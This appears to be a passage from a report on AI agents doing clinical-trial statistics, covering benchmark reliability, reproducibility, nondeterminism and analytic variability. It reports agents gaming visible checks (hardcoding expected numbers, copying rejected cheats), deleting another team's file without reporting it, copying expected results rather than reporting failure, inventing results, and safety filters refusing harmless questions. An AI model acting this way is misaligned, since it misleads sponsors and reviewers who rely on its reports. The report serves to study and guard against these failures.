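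Still, agents would probably make fewer errors in trial work than the 35% rate suggests. Many of the tasks are obscure, such as scoring the finances of listed companies or tracing survival in the fossil record. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the output of one particular function, so an agent that chose another defensible method would be marked wrong, but a trial's SAP normally names the method. With documentation, the agents did best in biostatistics and epidemiology, where accuracy rose from 31% to 75%. The models tested are also older than the current ones. The newest OpenAI models in the test belong to the GPT-5.6 family, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and its successors.

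An RStatBench task asks for one or a few numbers, while a clinical table may have dozens of cells. Documentation also does not help an agent that misreads the request. In one task, all ten AI models had the documentation for the right function, but each reported a measure of fit from a statistical model with different settings from those requested.

### Assumptions, dates and missing values

Agents seem to skip checking a method's assumptions more from habit than from inability. In Wu and colleagues' eye-clinic study, the agent tested the Cox model's main assumption only when the researchers told it to. Strale and colleagues did not score assumption checking.

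There is less evidence on how agents handle dates and missing values than their importance in trials warrants. Strale and colleagues had both programs leave out patients with missing values. Sun and colleagues included a task on cleaning records of drug doses but report accuracy by scientific field, so their results do not show whether dates caused particular trouble.

An agent's high score on clean data is poor evidence that it will handle incomplete dates correctly. For example, a patient might remember only that a headache began "in March". If the first dose was on 14 March, the headache counts as a side effect under one rule for filling in the missing day and as a pre-existing complaint under another. The statistical analysis plan (SAP) should give the rule, and the agent has to apply it to every incomplete date.

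### Right once and right every time

A benchmark usually reports how often a model is right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) also measured how often a model is right on every try. They wrote 544 short questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. They gave each question six times to 18 models, including the leading ones of November 2026, without letting them run code or search the web.

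From those answers they estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 tries right if it answered each of the four variants four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 right for only 86% of the groups. The gap was wider for some other well-known models:

| Model | One try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a group |
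|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try, but by 29 points when every answer must be right. Safety filters that blocked harmless questions account for a small part of the 29-point gap. Without those refusals, Opus would score 67.4% in the last column.

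The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these are not general error rates. An agent with R would also avoid many of the mistakes by computing the answer. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of a sample correctly even after the researchers had discarded the questions that people found hardest.

When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, it usually gets it wrong again, so running it twice and comparing the answers would reveal very few of its errors. The table shows that it got four tries in a row right 97.5% of the time, almost the same as for one try. If its failures were random, with a 2.2% chance of error each time, that figure would be about 91.5%. Other models were less consistent. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions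 that it sometimes did.

Reading images is the main weakness. Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-try score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 on visual ones.

Charts account for only 28 of the 544 questions, so the 73% is not an error rate for reading charts. Still, it suggests that an agent should take a survival estimate from the data behind a Kaplan-Meier curve rather than from the image. It is also a reason for a person to check each finished figure, since an agent that inspects its own plot for swapped labels or a missing curve is relying on what may be its weakest skill. Many of the errors would also be hard to spot. In 40% of the cases Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by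 one or had a single wrong element.

The exam doesn't show how reliably agents calculate with dates and times. The researchers had planned a category for these calculations, but none of its questions passed their quality checks.

### What 99% means for a hundred tables

Suppose that an agent gets each table right 99% of the time. This is a made-up figure, and a generous one given the results above. If an error in one table has no bearing on errors in the others, the chance that all 100 tables in a package are right is

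0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So almost two packages in three would contain at least one wrong table. With 500 outputs, the upper end of Yan's range for a Phase 3 trial, the chance of a clean package almost vanishes:

| Each output right | All 100 right | All 500 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% |

For a 95% chance that 100 tables are all correct, an agent must get no more than about one table in 2,000 wrong. A 100-task test is too small to show whether an agent is that reliable, because an agent that gets one task in 200 wrong would still be quite likely to get a perfect score.

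In practice, errors are correlated because many tables share datasets and code. Suppose that ten programs produce the 100 tables, ten tables each, and that each program has a 1% chance of an error that makes all its tables wrong. The chance that a package has no errors is now 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The average is still one wrong table per package, but wrong tables now occur in groups of ten, so most packages have none and the rest have at least ten.

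A reviewer who recomputes ten tables chosen at random from 100 has a 10% chance of finding the error if one table is wrong, and a 67% chance of finding at least one error if ten are wrong. The reviewer has to recompute the tables from the source data. If the safety population flag is wrong in ADaM, every table built on it will have the same wrong denominator, so comparing the tables with one another won't reveal the error.

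Correlated errors are a bigger problem when one agent checks another. If two agents each get 1% of tables wrong and their errors are independent, both will get the same table wrong only once in 10,000. Using models from different companies should bring the real rate closer to that, but different models often fail at the same thing. Kelly and colleagues found one group of spatial questions in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though most had little trouble with the other three. Similarly, all ten models tested on RStatBench failed the same task. If a request is easy to misread, a second model may well misread it too.

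### When the agent can see the check

Besides making mistakes, an agent can pass a check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated in this way, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

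None of this measures clinical analysis. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared software store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. We can't infer from such cases that GPT-6.2 Astra would fake 0.8% of a trial's tables. But the models differ so much that a sponsor has good reason to consider cheating as well as accuracy when choosing one.

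The risk in a trial is greatest where the agent can see the answer it has to match. Suppose a second programmer has found 12 patients with headaches, and the agent's instructions are to revise its own program until the two results agree. The agent's first attempt gives 15 because it counts rows instead of patients. The agent could correct that mistake, but it could also drop three rows for no good reason or write the number 12 into the code. The comparison passes in all three cases, so a match is no longer good evidence that the program is right.

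Agents do take such shortcuts when they can see the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed.

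The sponsor can remove much of the opportunity to cheat by keeping the second programmer's code and results where the agent can't read them. If several agents share a workspace, the sponsor should probably also remove rejected programs from it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

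## Reproducing a result and repeating an agent's run

A sponsor who reruns the frozen headache program next year should get 12 (5.0%) again, but an agent given the same request again may well write a different program. People call both rerunning the program and repeating the request "reproducing" the result, and they sometimes also use the word for running a new trial to see whether other patients get headaches too.

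Rerunning saved code on the same data tests computational reproducibility, the only kind discussed so far. Giving the agent its task again tests the agent's consistency. Repeating the study with new data, usually called replication, tests the finding itself. In *Improving computational reproducibility in the social sciences*, Reiss, Adler and colleagues recommend rerunning the code before anyone attempts a replication. Even these reruns often fail. The paper cites success rates from below 20% of papers, if missing code or data counts as a failure, to over 85% of claims at journals that require authors to share both.

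Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. Two sessions with an agent may produce different programs that both print 12. A new trial may find headaches in 8% of patients even though every program in the first trial was correct.

### Why the same prompt can give different output

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

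probability of a token ∝ exp(score ÷ temperature)

Suppose the agent has reached the last line of the headache program, and each choice it could make there is a single token. At temperature 1, it has an 80% chance of counting patients and a 20% chance of counting rows. At temperature 0.5, the chances become 94% and 6%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

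Temperature 0 should therefore give the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't, because the scores themselves can change slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A difference this small does not matter in a table of percentages. But an LLM performs billions of operations for each token, usually with much coarser rounding. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order.

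The order changes because the supplier's server handles several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a graphics processor has to add four numbers for one request. If the request is alone in its batch, the processor splits the sum in two to save time and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, the processor already has enough parallel work and adds the numbers from left to right. The text a user receives can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

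Horace He and others at the AI lab Thinking Machines identified varying batch sizes as the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. They then rewrote the basic operations so that additions always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. With this change, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

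A single changed token can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal server load. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched exactly, but almost nothing matched after the first difference. An agent's session can magnify this effect, since the model reads the output of its earlier programs before it writes the next one.

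Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the Thinking Machines remedy. Gond and colleagues found that, with this remedy, a single request that needed repeatable output on a shared server cut the speed for all eleven requests in the batch by 56%. They suggest this slowdown may be why people mostly use the remedy for debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues have a faster method, which pads every batch to the same size while the model is generating text, and processes 15 to 324% more text in the same time.

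None of this helps if the supplier changes the model. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) could get two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, only under undated names, so OpenAI could replace either model without changing its name. Liu therefore had to repeat the old runs before comparing them with new ones, and found that the models still behaved in roughly the same way.

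### How much repeated runs differ

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a routine data task using twelve yearly files of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, with 3,718 records in all. The models had to write code to combine the files, mark reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a plot. Cui and Alexander asked for either one script or five in turn, at four temperatures, and made ten attempts at each combination of model, request type and temperature, 480 in total.

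Even at temperature 0, the regression slope varied in size and sign across the ten attempts. Most attempts, like the human analyst, found no statistically significant relationship, but a few of the single scripts gave results that could lead a reader to the opposite conclusion.

The differences arose mainly before the regression, when the programs prepared the data. Some left out a file or read the years differently. Some sorted tied records in a different order, which changed which record counted as a person's first appointment. Others differed in whether they kept records with no organisation name.

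Trial data require similar decisions. If a patient has two blood pressure readings on the morning before the first dose, the program needs a rule for which one is the baseline. The SAP or dataset specification would normally give that rule, whereas Cui and Alexander deliberately left some details open, as a manager might with a junior analyst. Full specifications should therefore reduce the variation, although the study doesn't show by how much. The models also couldn't run their code and correct it. Gemini Flash 3 completed all of its single-script attempts but none of its five-script attempts, because its second script mishandled a file path each time. An agent could probably have fixed that from the error message.

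Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied agents that could do so. The agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The researchers scored each finished program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the AUC, which works like concordance and is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.715.

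The researchers made 584 runs in all. In the main experiment, three agents each worked with two openly available models, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times under fixed settings. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of comparisons. A sponsor that tries two agents three times each may learn very little about which is better.

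Rerunning a finished program gave far more consistent scores than rerunning the agent. When the researchers retrained the model from a delivered file, the new score was within about 0.0002 of the original in the cases they checked. Two runs of the same pairing differed by 0.0147 on average, roughly seventy times as much. Nearly all of the variation therefore came from differences in what the agent wrote.

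Newer commercial models also vary between runs. Liu asked agents whether they had found a way to forecast simulated monthly stock returns better than the historical average does. Two runs on identical data gave different yes-or-no answers 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. These agents chose their own methods and standard of evidence, whereas a SAP would specify both.

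Sessions may also look more alike than they are. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents did each of 19 tasks ten times. The sequence of tools they used was fairly consistent (average score 0.87), but the details of each call, such as search queries and date formats, were less so (0.69). In a trial, a date format can affect whether a headache is counted as having started after the first dose.

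Agreement between runs does not guarantee that the result is right. In two of the modes in the eye-clinic study, all three repeats lost the same 184 eyes.

### If the code is frozen, does the agent's variation matter?

When an agent writes an analysis program, only the frozen code has to be reproducible. The same reasoning applies to human programmers. No regulator asks whether a programmer would write the same headache program twice, but the program the sponsor keeps has to give the same answer each time it runs.

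This is a good argument, and the flight study supports it. But it holds only if the whole calculation is in the code, nobody typed in a figure by hand, the software environment stays the same, and someone recorded how they chose this version of the program.

The first assumption can fail during a long session. An agent might correct a misspelled treatment code directly in a data file, then save a final script that starts from the corrected file. The script runs on that computer, but on the original data it crashes or gives a different count. The sponsor can detect this by copying only the original data and the code to an empty environment and running everything from the beginning. Making the original data read-only prevents the problem.

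A rerun won't reveal a figure that someone typed in, because a program with "12" written into it will print 12 every time. An agent can type in a figure without trying to cheat. To divide patients into an older and a younger half, it might calculate their median age, see 63 in the output, and write `AGE > 63` in its next program. That works until a late correction to the data moves the median to 64. A reviewer can look for typed-in figures by changing a copy of the data. Deleting one patient's headache records, for example, should change the cell from 12 (5.0%) to 11 (4.6%). The reviewer can also search the code for numbers and check that each one comes from the SAP.

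Vangala and Malik (2026) studied the software environment directly in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*. They asked three coding agents to complete 50 programming tasks in each of four languages and to list every software package each program needed, with its exact version. They then ran each program on a system with only the listed packages installed.

In Python, 88% of Codex's programs ran at the first attempt, compared with 86% of Claude Code's and 32% of Gemini's. In other languages, the rate ranged from 96% for Claude Code in JavaScript to 18% for Claude Code in Java. After up to ten rounds of repair, nearly all the programs ran, so the agents could usually fix the problem once they saw the error. The agents rarely chose the same packages when they repeated a task. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, an earlier study by the same group (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues,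 2025), found that 68.3% of 300 projects ran without changes, and that the rate for Python projects was 89.2%.

Neither study tested R or SAS, the main languages of trial analysis. A drug company can avoid most of these failures by having the agent write code for an environment the company has already fixed, instead of letting the agent choose packages.

A different software version is a worse problem than a missing package when the program runs without an error message but gives a different number. In 2019, for example, R 3.6.0 changed how `sample()` draws random numbers, so the same program with the same seed can select different patients in versions of R before and after the change.

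The last assumption concerns discarded runs. If a statistician runs the agent five times and keeps one program, that program may be reproducible, but it doesn't record the other four or why the statistician rejected them. If the statistician kept the one with the most favourable result, the report overstates the evidence for the drug.

Choosing the run with the highest score can also select a program that broke the rules. In the flight study's main experiment, the agent's program broke the rules on how it could use the data in 10 of the 312 runs, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation. Those 10 runs included the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts improved the result after they had rejected the rule-breaking programs.

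In a trial, the sponsor should keep every version and the reason for choosing one. Preferably, the sponsor should choose before anyone can see each version's result. Programmers often develop their code with dummy treatment assignments, which hide the real comparison between the drug and placebo, and this would also work with an agent.

Freezing the code also solves the problem only until the code next has to change. After a protocol amendment, someone may ask the agent to add one more condition to the headache program, and the agent may rewrite other lines as well. The two versions could then differ for reasons unrelated to the amendment, so the programmer needs to compare the old and new code line by line and run both on the old data to see which numbers change.

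### What makes code rerunnable

Most of the remedies are ordinary good practice that predates agents. Reiss and colleagues recommend nearly all of the following:

- **A single entry script.** One file, often called `run_all.R`, runs every other program in the right order, so nobody has to remember that the safety population comes before the headache table.
- **Package versions.** A lockfile lists the exact version of R and of every package. The R tool renv can create one and use it to reinstall the same versions later.
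- **Random seeds.** Methods such as bootstrapping, or filling in missing values several times, use random numbers. A fixed seed makes the program draw the same ones each time, as long as the software version is also the same.
- **Data checksums.** A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character changes. By comparing checksums before the analysis starts, the entry script can stop if someone has replaced Monday's data with Thursday's.
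- **Containers.** A container packages the code with its system libraries and settings. The settings matter because the computer's language setting, for example, can change the order in which R sorts text.

An agent can write most of this itself. Reiss and colleagues report promising early experience using agents to find undeclared packages and file paths that exist on only one computer. The test that matters is still to have someone run everything in a fresh environment, preferably someone who did not write it.

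The sponsor should also decide in advance how closely a repeated result must match the original. A count of 12 patients should be exactly 12 on every computer. Estimates from a model fitted by repeated approximation may differ in the last decimal places from one computer to another, so it would be reasonable to require agreement only in the digits shown in the table.

### When the model is part of the calculation

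Freezing the code does not ensure a reproducible result if the code calls an LLM when it runs. For example, if an LLM assigns codes to patients' descriptions of their symptoms, its answers can still differ between runs of the same program.

A sponsor that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy of the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and use a server that produces repeatable output. Zhao and colleagues promise identical text only if the model, settings, hardware and software stay the same and the model is divided among processors in the same way. That is a lot to preserve for the many years in which a regulator might ask about a trial. A sponsor that uses a model on a supplier's server can't preserve these conditions, because the supplier can change the software or hardware at any time.

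The more practical solution is for the sponsor to run the model once, store the term it gave each description, and treat the stored list as data. The remaining steps are ordinary code that anyone can rerun. Liu similarly kept complete transcripts of the agents' runs, so others can rebuild the article's tables without calling a model again.

This makes the table reproducible but not the coding, which matters when new data arrive. If the model has changed since the first batch of patients, it may code the same phrase differently for a patient who joined in March and one who joined in September.

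So the sponsor also has to measure how much the answers vary. It could give the model the same 1,000 descriptions ten times and count how many receive more than one term across the runs. If 15 do, a medical coder can settle them by hand. The sponsor can also recompute the headache cell from each of the ten runs. A range of 11 to 13 patients would be useful to a reviewer, and Reiss and colleagues suggest stating an acceptable range for analyses of this kind.

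Repeatability alone would not be enough to show that a model's output is correct, even though Annex 22 of the EU's manufacturing rules calls for identical outputs from identical inputs. A model can misread the same phrase in the same way every time. Finding that error requires comparing the model's terms with terms that human coders chose independently.

### Agents that rerun other people's work

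Agents can also do the checking, by rerunning a published analysis. Two studies of this, a year apart, seem to contradict each other.

*REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 112 social science papers, providing the data and code for each. The agents scored each paper from 1 (the main findings could not be reproduced) to 4 (they were fully reproducible). The best of three existing agents gave the same score as human experts, who had already examined every paper, on 21.4% of papers, below the 25% expected from choosing scores at random.

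That agent gave no valid score for more than half of the papers, which explains much of the poor result. With better instructions, including one to record a provisional score at the start, accuracy rose to 36.6%. That is still lower than the 43% an agent would have scored by answering 4 every time, since 4 was the correct score for 48 of the 112 papers. *PaperRepro* (2026) later improved on the best earlier result by 21.9% in relative terms and corrected some errors in the test.

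By June 2026, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues had tested two coding agents on 221 results from 54 papers (*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, 2026). Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right, and every tested result right in 78.0% of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. Claude Code always worked around missing packages and broken file paths, whereas Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

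The agents in the later study were much newer. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while Hu and colleagues had used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The later study's task was also easier. Apart from ten tasks where essential material was missing, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs of the code. The agent had to get working code to run and report the right number, whereas in REPRO-Bench it had to judge whether the paper, the code and the data agreed, and some of the code contained mistakes.

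Agents have become very good at reproducing results. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now lists that benchmark, another test of rerunning scientific code, as solved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan, 2026) argues that a solved test can still show whether agents take shortcuts and how reliable they are.

An agent like this could rerun a trial's whole package of tables in a clean environment and report every number that doesn't match the original. It would confirm that the headache program prints 15, but it might not detect that the correct number is 12.

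An agent's accuracy also depends on what else it can see. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the files, both agents became slightly more accurate overall. But on the ten tasks that were impossible to reproduce, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, apparently because it tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the remedy is simple. The sponsor can give the agent the data and code without the study report, then use an ordinary program to compare the agent's numbers with those in the report.

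## When several defensible analyses disagree

Two statisticians can analyse the same trial data without making a mistake and still get different results. Suppose a patient's headache began on the day of the first dose, and the clinic recorded no times. One statistician counts it as a possible side effect, to be cautious. Another leaves it out because nobody can show that it came after the dose. The first gets 12 patients with headaches and the second gets 11. Statisticians use the term "analytic variability" for differences that come from defensible choices like these.

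### Twenty-nine teams and one question about football

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams had the same records, covering 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias, and nine did not.

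The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables such as a player's position, height or age. They also differed in how they allowed for the same players and referees appearing in the data many times. Neither the analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs about referees, nor the marks they gave each other's methods explained much of the spread.

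The count of 20 against 9 makes the disagreement look larger than it was, since 25 of the 29 odds ratios were between 0.96 and 1.48. One team's odds ratio of 1.03 counts as evidence of bias because its confidence interval was very narrow, while another team's 1.18 does not. The highest estimate, 2.93, was among the nine because its interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66.

Football may also be an unusually difficult case. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a broader test, with 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only about a third of the reanalyses came close to the original effect size. Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational data. This is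 mildly reassuring for randomised clinical trials, where chance decides who gets the drug and analysts therefore have less reason to disagree about what to adjust for.

### Choice, error and chance

Counting headaches instead of patients is an error, because nobody would defend it once they noticed it. Random variation between an agent's runs also differs from defensible disagreement, since the agent may write two different programs without having a reason for either. But if the plan doesn't cover headaches on the day of the first dose, chance may determine which defensible rule the agent uses.

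Experts don't always agree on whether an analytic decision is a defensible choice or an error. Some analysis teams in the football study adjusted for each player's club and league. The data gave only the club and league at the time of collection, but the red cards came from whole careers, during which many players had moved. One team leader found that this adjustment might explain some of the non-significant results, and the analysts then argued over whether it was defensible. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used it to rerun their models without it, but let each team decide which version to keep.

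### Nearly 5,000 AI analysts

Human studies like these take months to organise, while agents can repeat them cheaply. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test:

- the football data, with the same question about red cards;
- a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers take longer over their tasks;
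- US election surveys, to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

The researchers fixed the estimand for each, so every agent was trying to estimate the same quantity. The agents chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which model to fit. They ran on four LLMs from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

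The researchers also gave each agent one of five personas through its instructions. The table shows how often a separate AI auditor rejected the resulting work.

| Persona | Instruction to the agent | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | No view on the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on the result | 22% |
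| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive analysis that is still defensible | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, by any means, without mentioning it in the report | 57% |

In the 3,303 of 4,946 runs that passed the audit, the agents still disagreed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. For the election surveys, some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

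The share of runs that found the hypothesis "supported" was higher with the strong confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. It is unclear from the article whether these figures include the rejected runs. Most of the difference came from the instruction to search for support. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

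The largest shift occurred in the randomised trial. Randomisation doesn't prevent selective analysis if the analyst can still choose the model, the adjustments and the treatment of awkward values after seeing the results.

Some of the spread must be random, because the researchers set the temperature to 1.0 to get varied analyses. But chance alone can't explain the differences between personas.

### Why an audit did not remove the spread

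The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a strict journal reviewer. It read each agent's full session, including the code and its output, so it could check whether the reported figures came from the data. In pilot runs, some agents had invented results or recalled the published football findings instead of doing the analysis. The auditor also scored whether the agent had estimated the right quantity, respected the study's design, tested its assumptions and drawn a conclusion supported by the numbers.

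These checks removed many confirmation-seeking runs and narrowed the gap between personas, but they couldn't close it because the auditor judged each run separately. If one agent excludes players with no skin-tone rating and another estimates the missing ratings, both methods may be sound, and both runs pass even if their answers differ.

Auditing a single run also does not protect against someone who starts 30 neutral agents and submits only the session with the best result.

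In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a belief alone could steer an agent's analysis if the agent had enough opportunity to search through possible analyses. Their agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, analysed four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions stated a belief about the answer and asked for a rigorous analysis, but did not ask for a particular result. The agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 for its report.

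In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which model to report. On immigration, the gap reached 72% of the one an earlier study found between human teams with opposing views. The agents still reached opposing conclusions after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

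Bertran and colleagues had found only a modest effect of belief. The most likely reason for the difference is that Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, which gave each agent far more results to choose from.

Here too, review did little to expose the problem. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, or 86%. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and a majority of the three passed 31. Agreement between the human reviewers was fairly weak, so a pass from one of them means less than it might seem. All the reviewers saw only a summary of the reported model, much as readers of a journal article do, and not the other 99 models.

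### Comparing one result with the alternatives

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. An ordinary p-value takes the analysis as fixed and asks how often chance would produce data with a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Their m-value takes the data as fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would give a result at least as extreme:

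m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

Suppose a sponsor reports a hazard ratio of 0.70, and 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses of the same data give 0.70 or lower. The m-value is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03, so the reported result is among the most favourable that acceptable analyses produce.

The researchers estimate it with what they call the agentic bootstrap. Agents with opposing and neutral views analyse the data many times, software records every model they try, and an AI reviewer removes the unsound ones. This left 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, at a cost of about $100. The central 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one.

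The researchers then compared 897 results from human teams with this distribution. If the human results were typical of it, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, which it may be. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and an unusual method can give an unusual result without selective reporting.

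For the same reason, a low m-value justifies asking questions but does not prove misconduct. A trial's statistician may have chosen a specialised method that is better than the agents' usual one. A high m-value does not prove that an analysis is correct either, because all the agents may make the same mistake.

### What a fixed list of choices misses

Any such comparison depends on knowing which choices the analysts made. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven things: the outcome, the exposure, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, how variables were constructed and the adjustments. Bertran and colleagues let their agents work freely, then sorted the choices into a fixed list. A third of the 1,120 choices they extracted from 207 of the football analyses did not fit the list.

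*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that derives the list from the code. An LLM marks each line or block that makes an analytic decision, then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names. It then checks whether one competent analyst could make any two of these decisions in the same script. If not, they are rival answers to the same question, which the researchers call a fork. People review the doubtful cases.

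The researchers applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the agents' football analyses and 19 from the human teams. They found 317 forks, most of which only a few analyses reached. To find the forks that mattered most, they looked for those that at least a quarter of the analyses reached and on which analysts were really divided. Their measure of division is the effective number of options:

effective number of options = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

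An even split between two options gives a score of 2, while a 90% to 10% split gives about 1.2. Seventeen forks scored above the threshold of 1.5.

The list that Bertran and colleagues used was missing 60% of the most common decision points. Reading the agents' reports wouldn't have filled the gap, because they covered only about 64% of the decisions in the code. The human teams' reports covered even fewer, about 53%.

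How an analyst calculated standard errors had the strongest association with the verdict on referee bias. Two less technical choices, how to handle players with no skin-tone rating and how to treat players in the middle of the scale, also had a clear association with it. This doesn't prove that either choice changed the verdict, because analysts who differed on one point often differed on others.

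The exact number of forks is not very meaningful, because the researchers got between 281 and 317 when they repeated the grouping on identical input. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again in a second, independent build.

### Twenty chances of a false positive

Analytic variability becomes dangerous when someone sees several results and reports the best one. Suppose that a drug has no effect, and that each test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result by luck. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

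1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a drug has no effect and 20 independent tests each use a two-sided 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive in the drug's favour is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. This calculation leaves out the half of false positives that would favour placebo, which a sponsor would not want to report.

Twenty analyses of one trial are not independent, because they use the same patients. If they are similar enough to behave like five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That chance would drop to 5% only if all 20 analyses always agreed on whether the result was significant.

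Agents make this kind of search very cheap. In the study by Miao and colleagues, each run tried 100 models, took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 runs would cost about $34. Statisticians can correct for multiple tests only if they know how many there were.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

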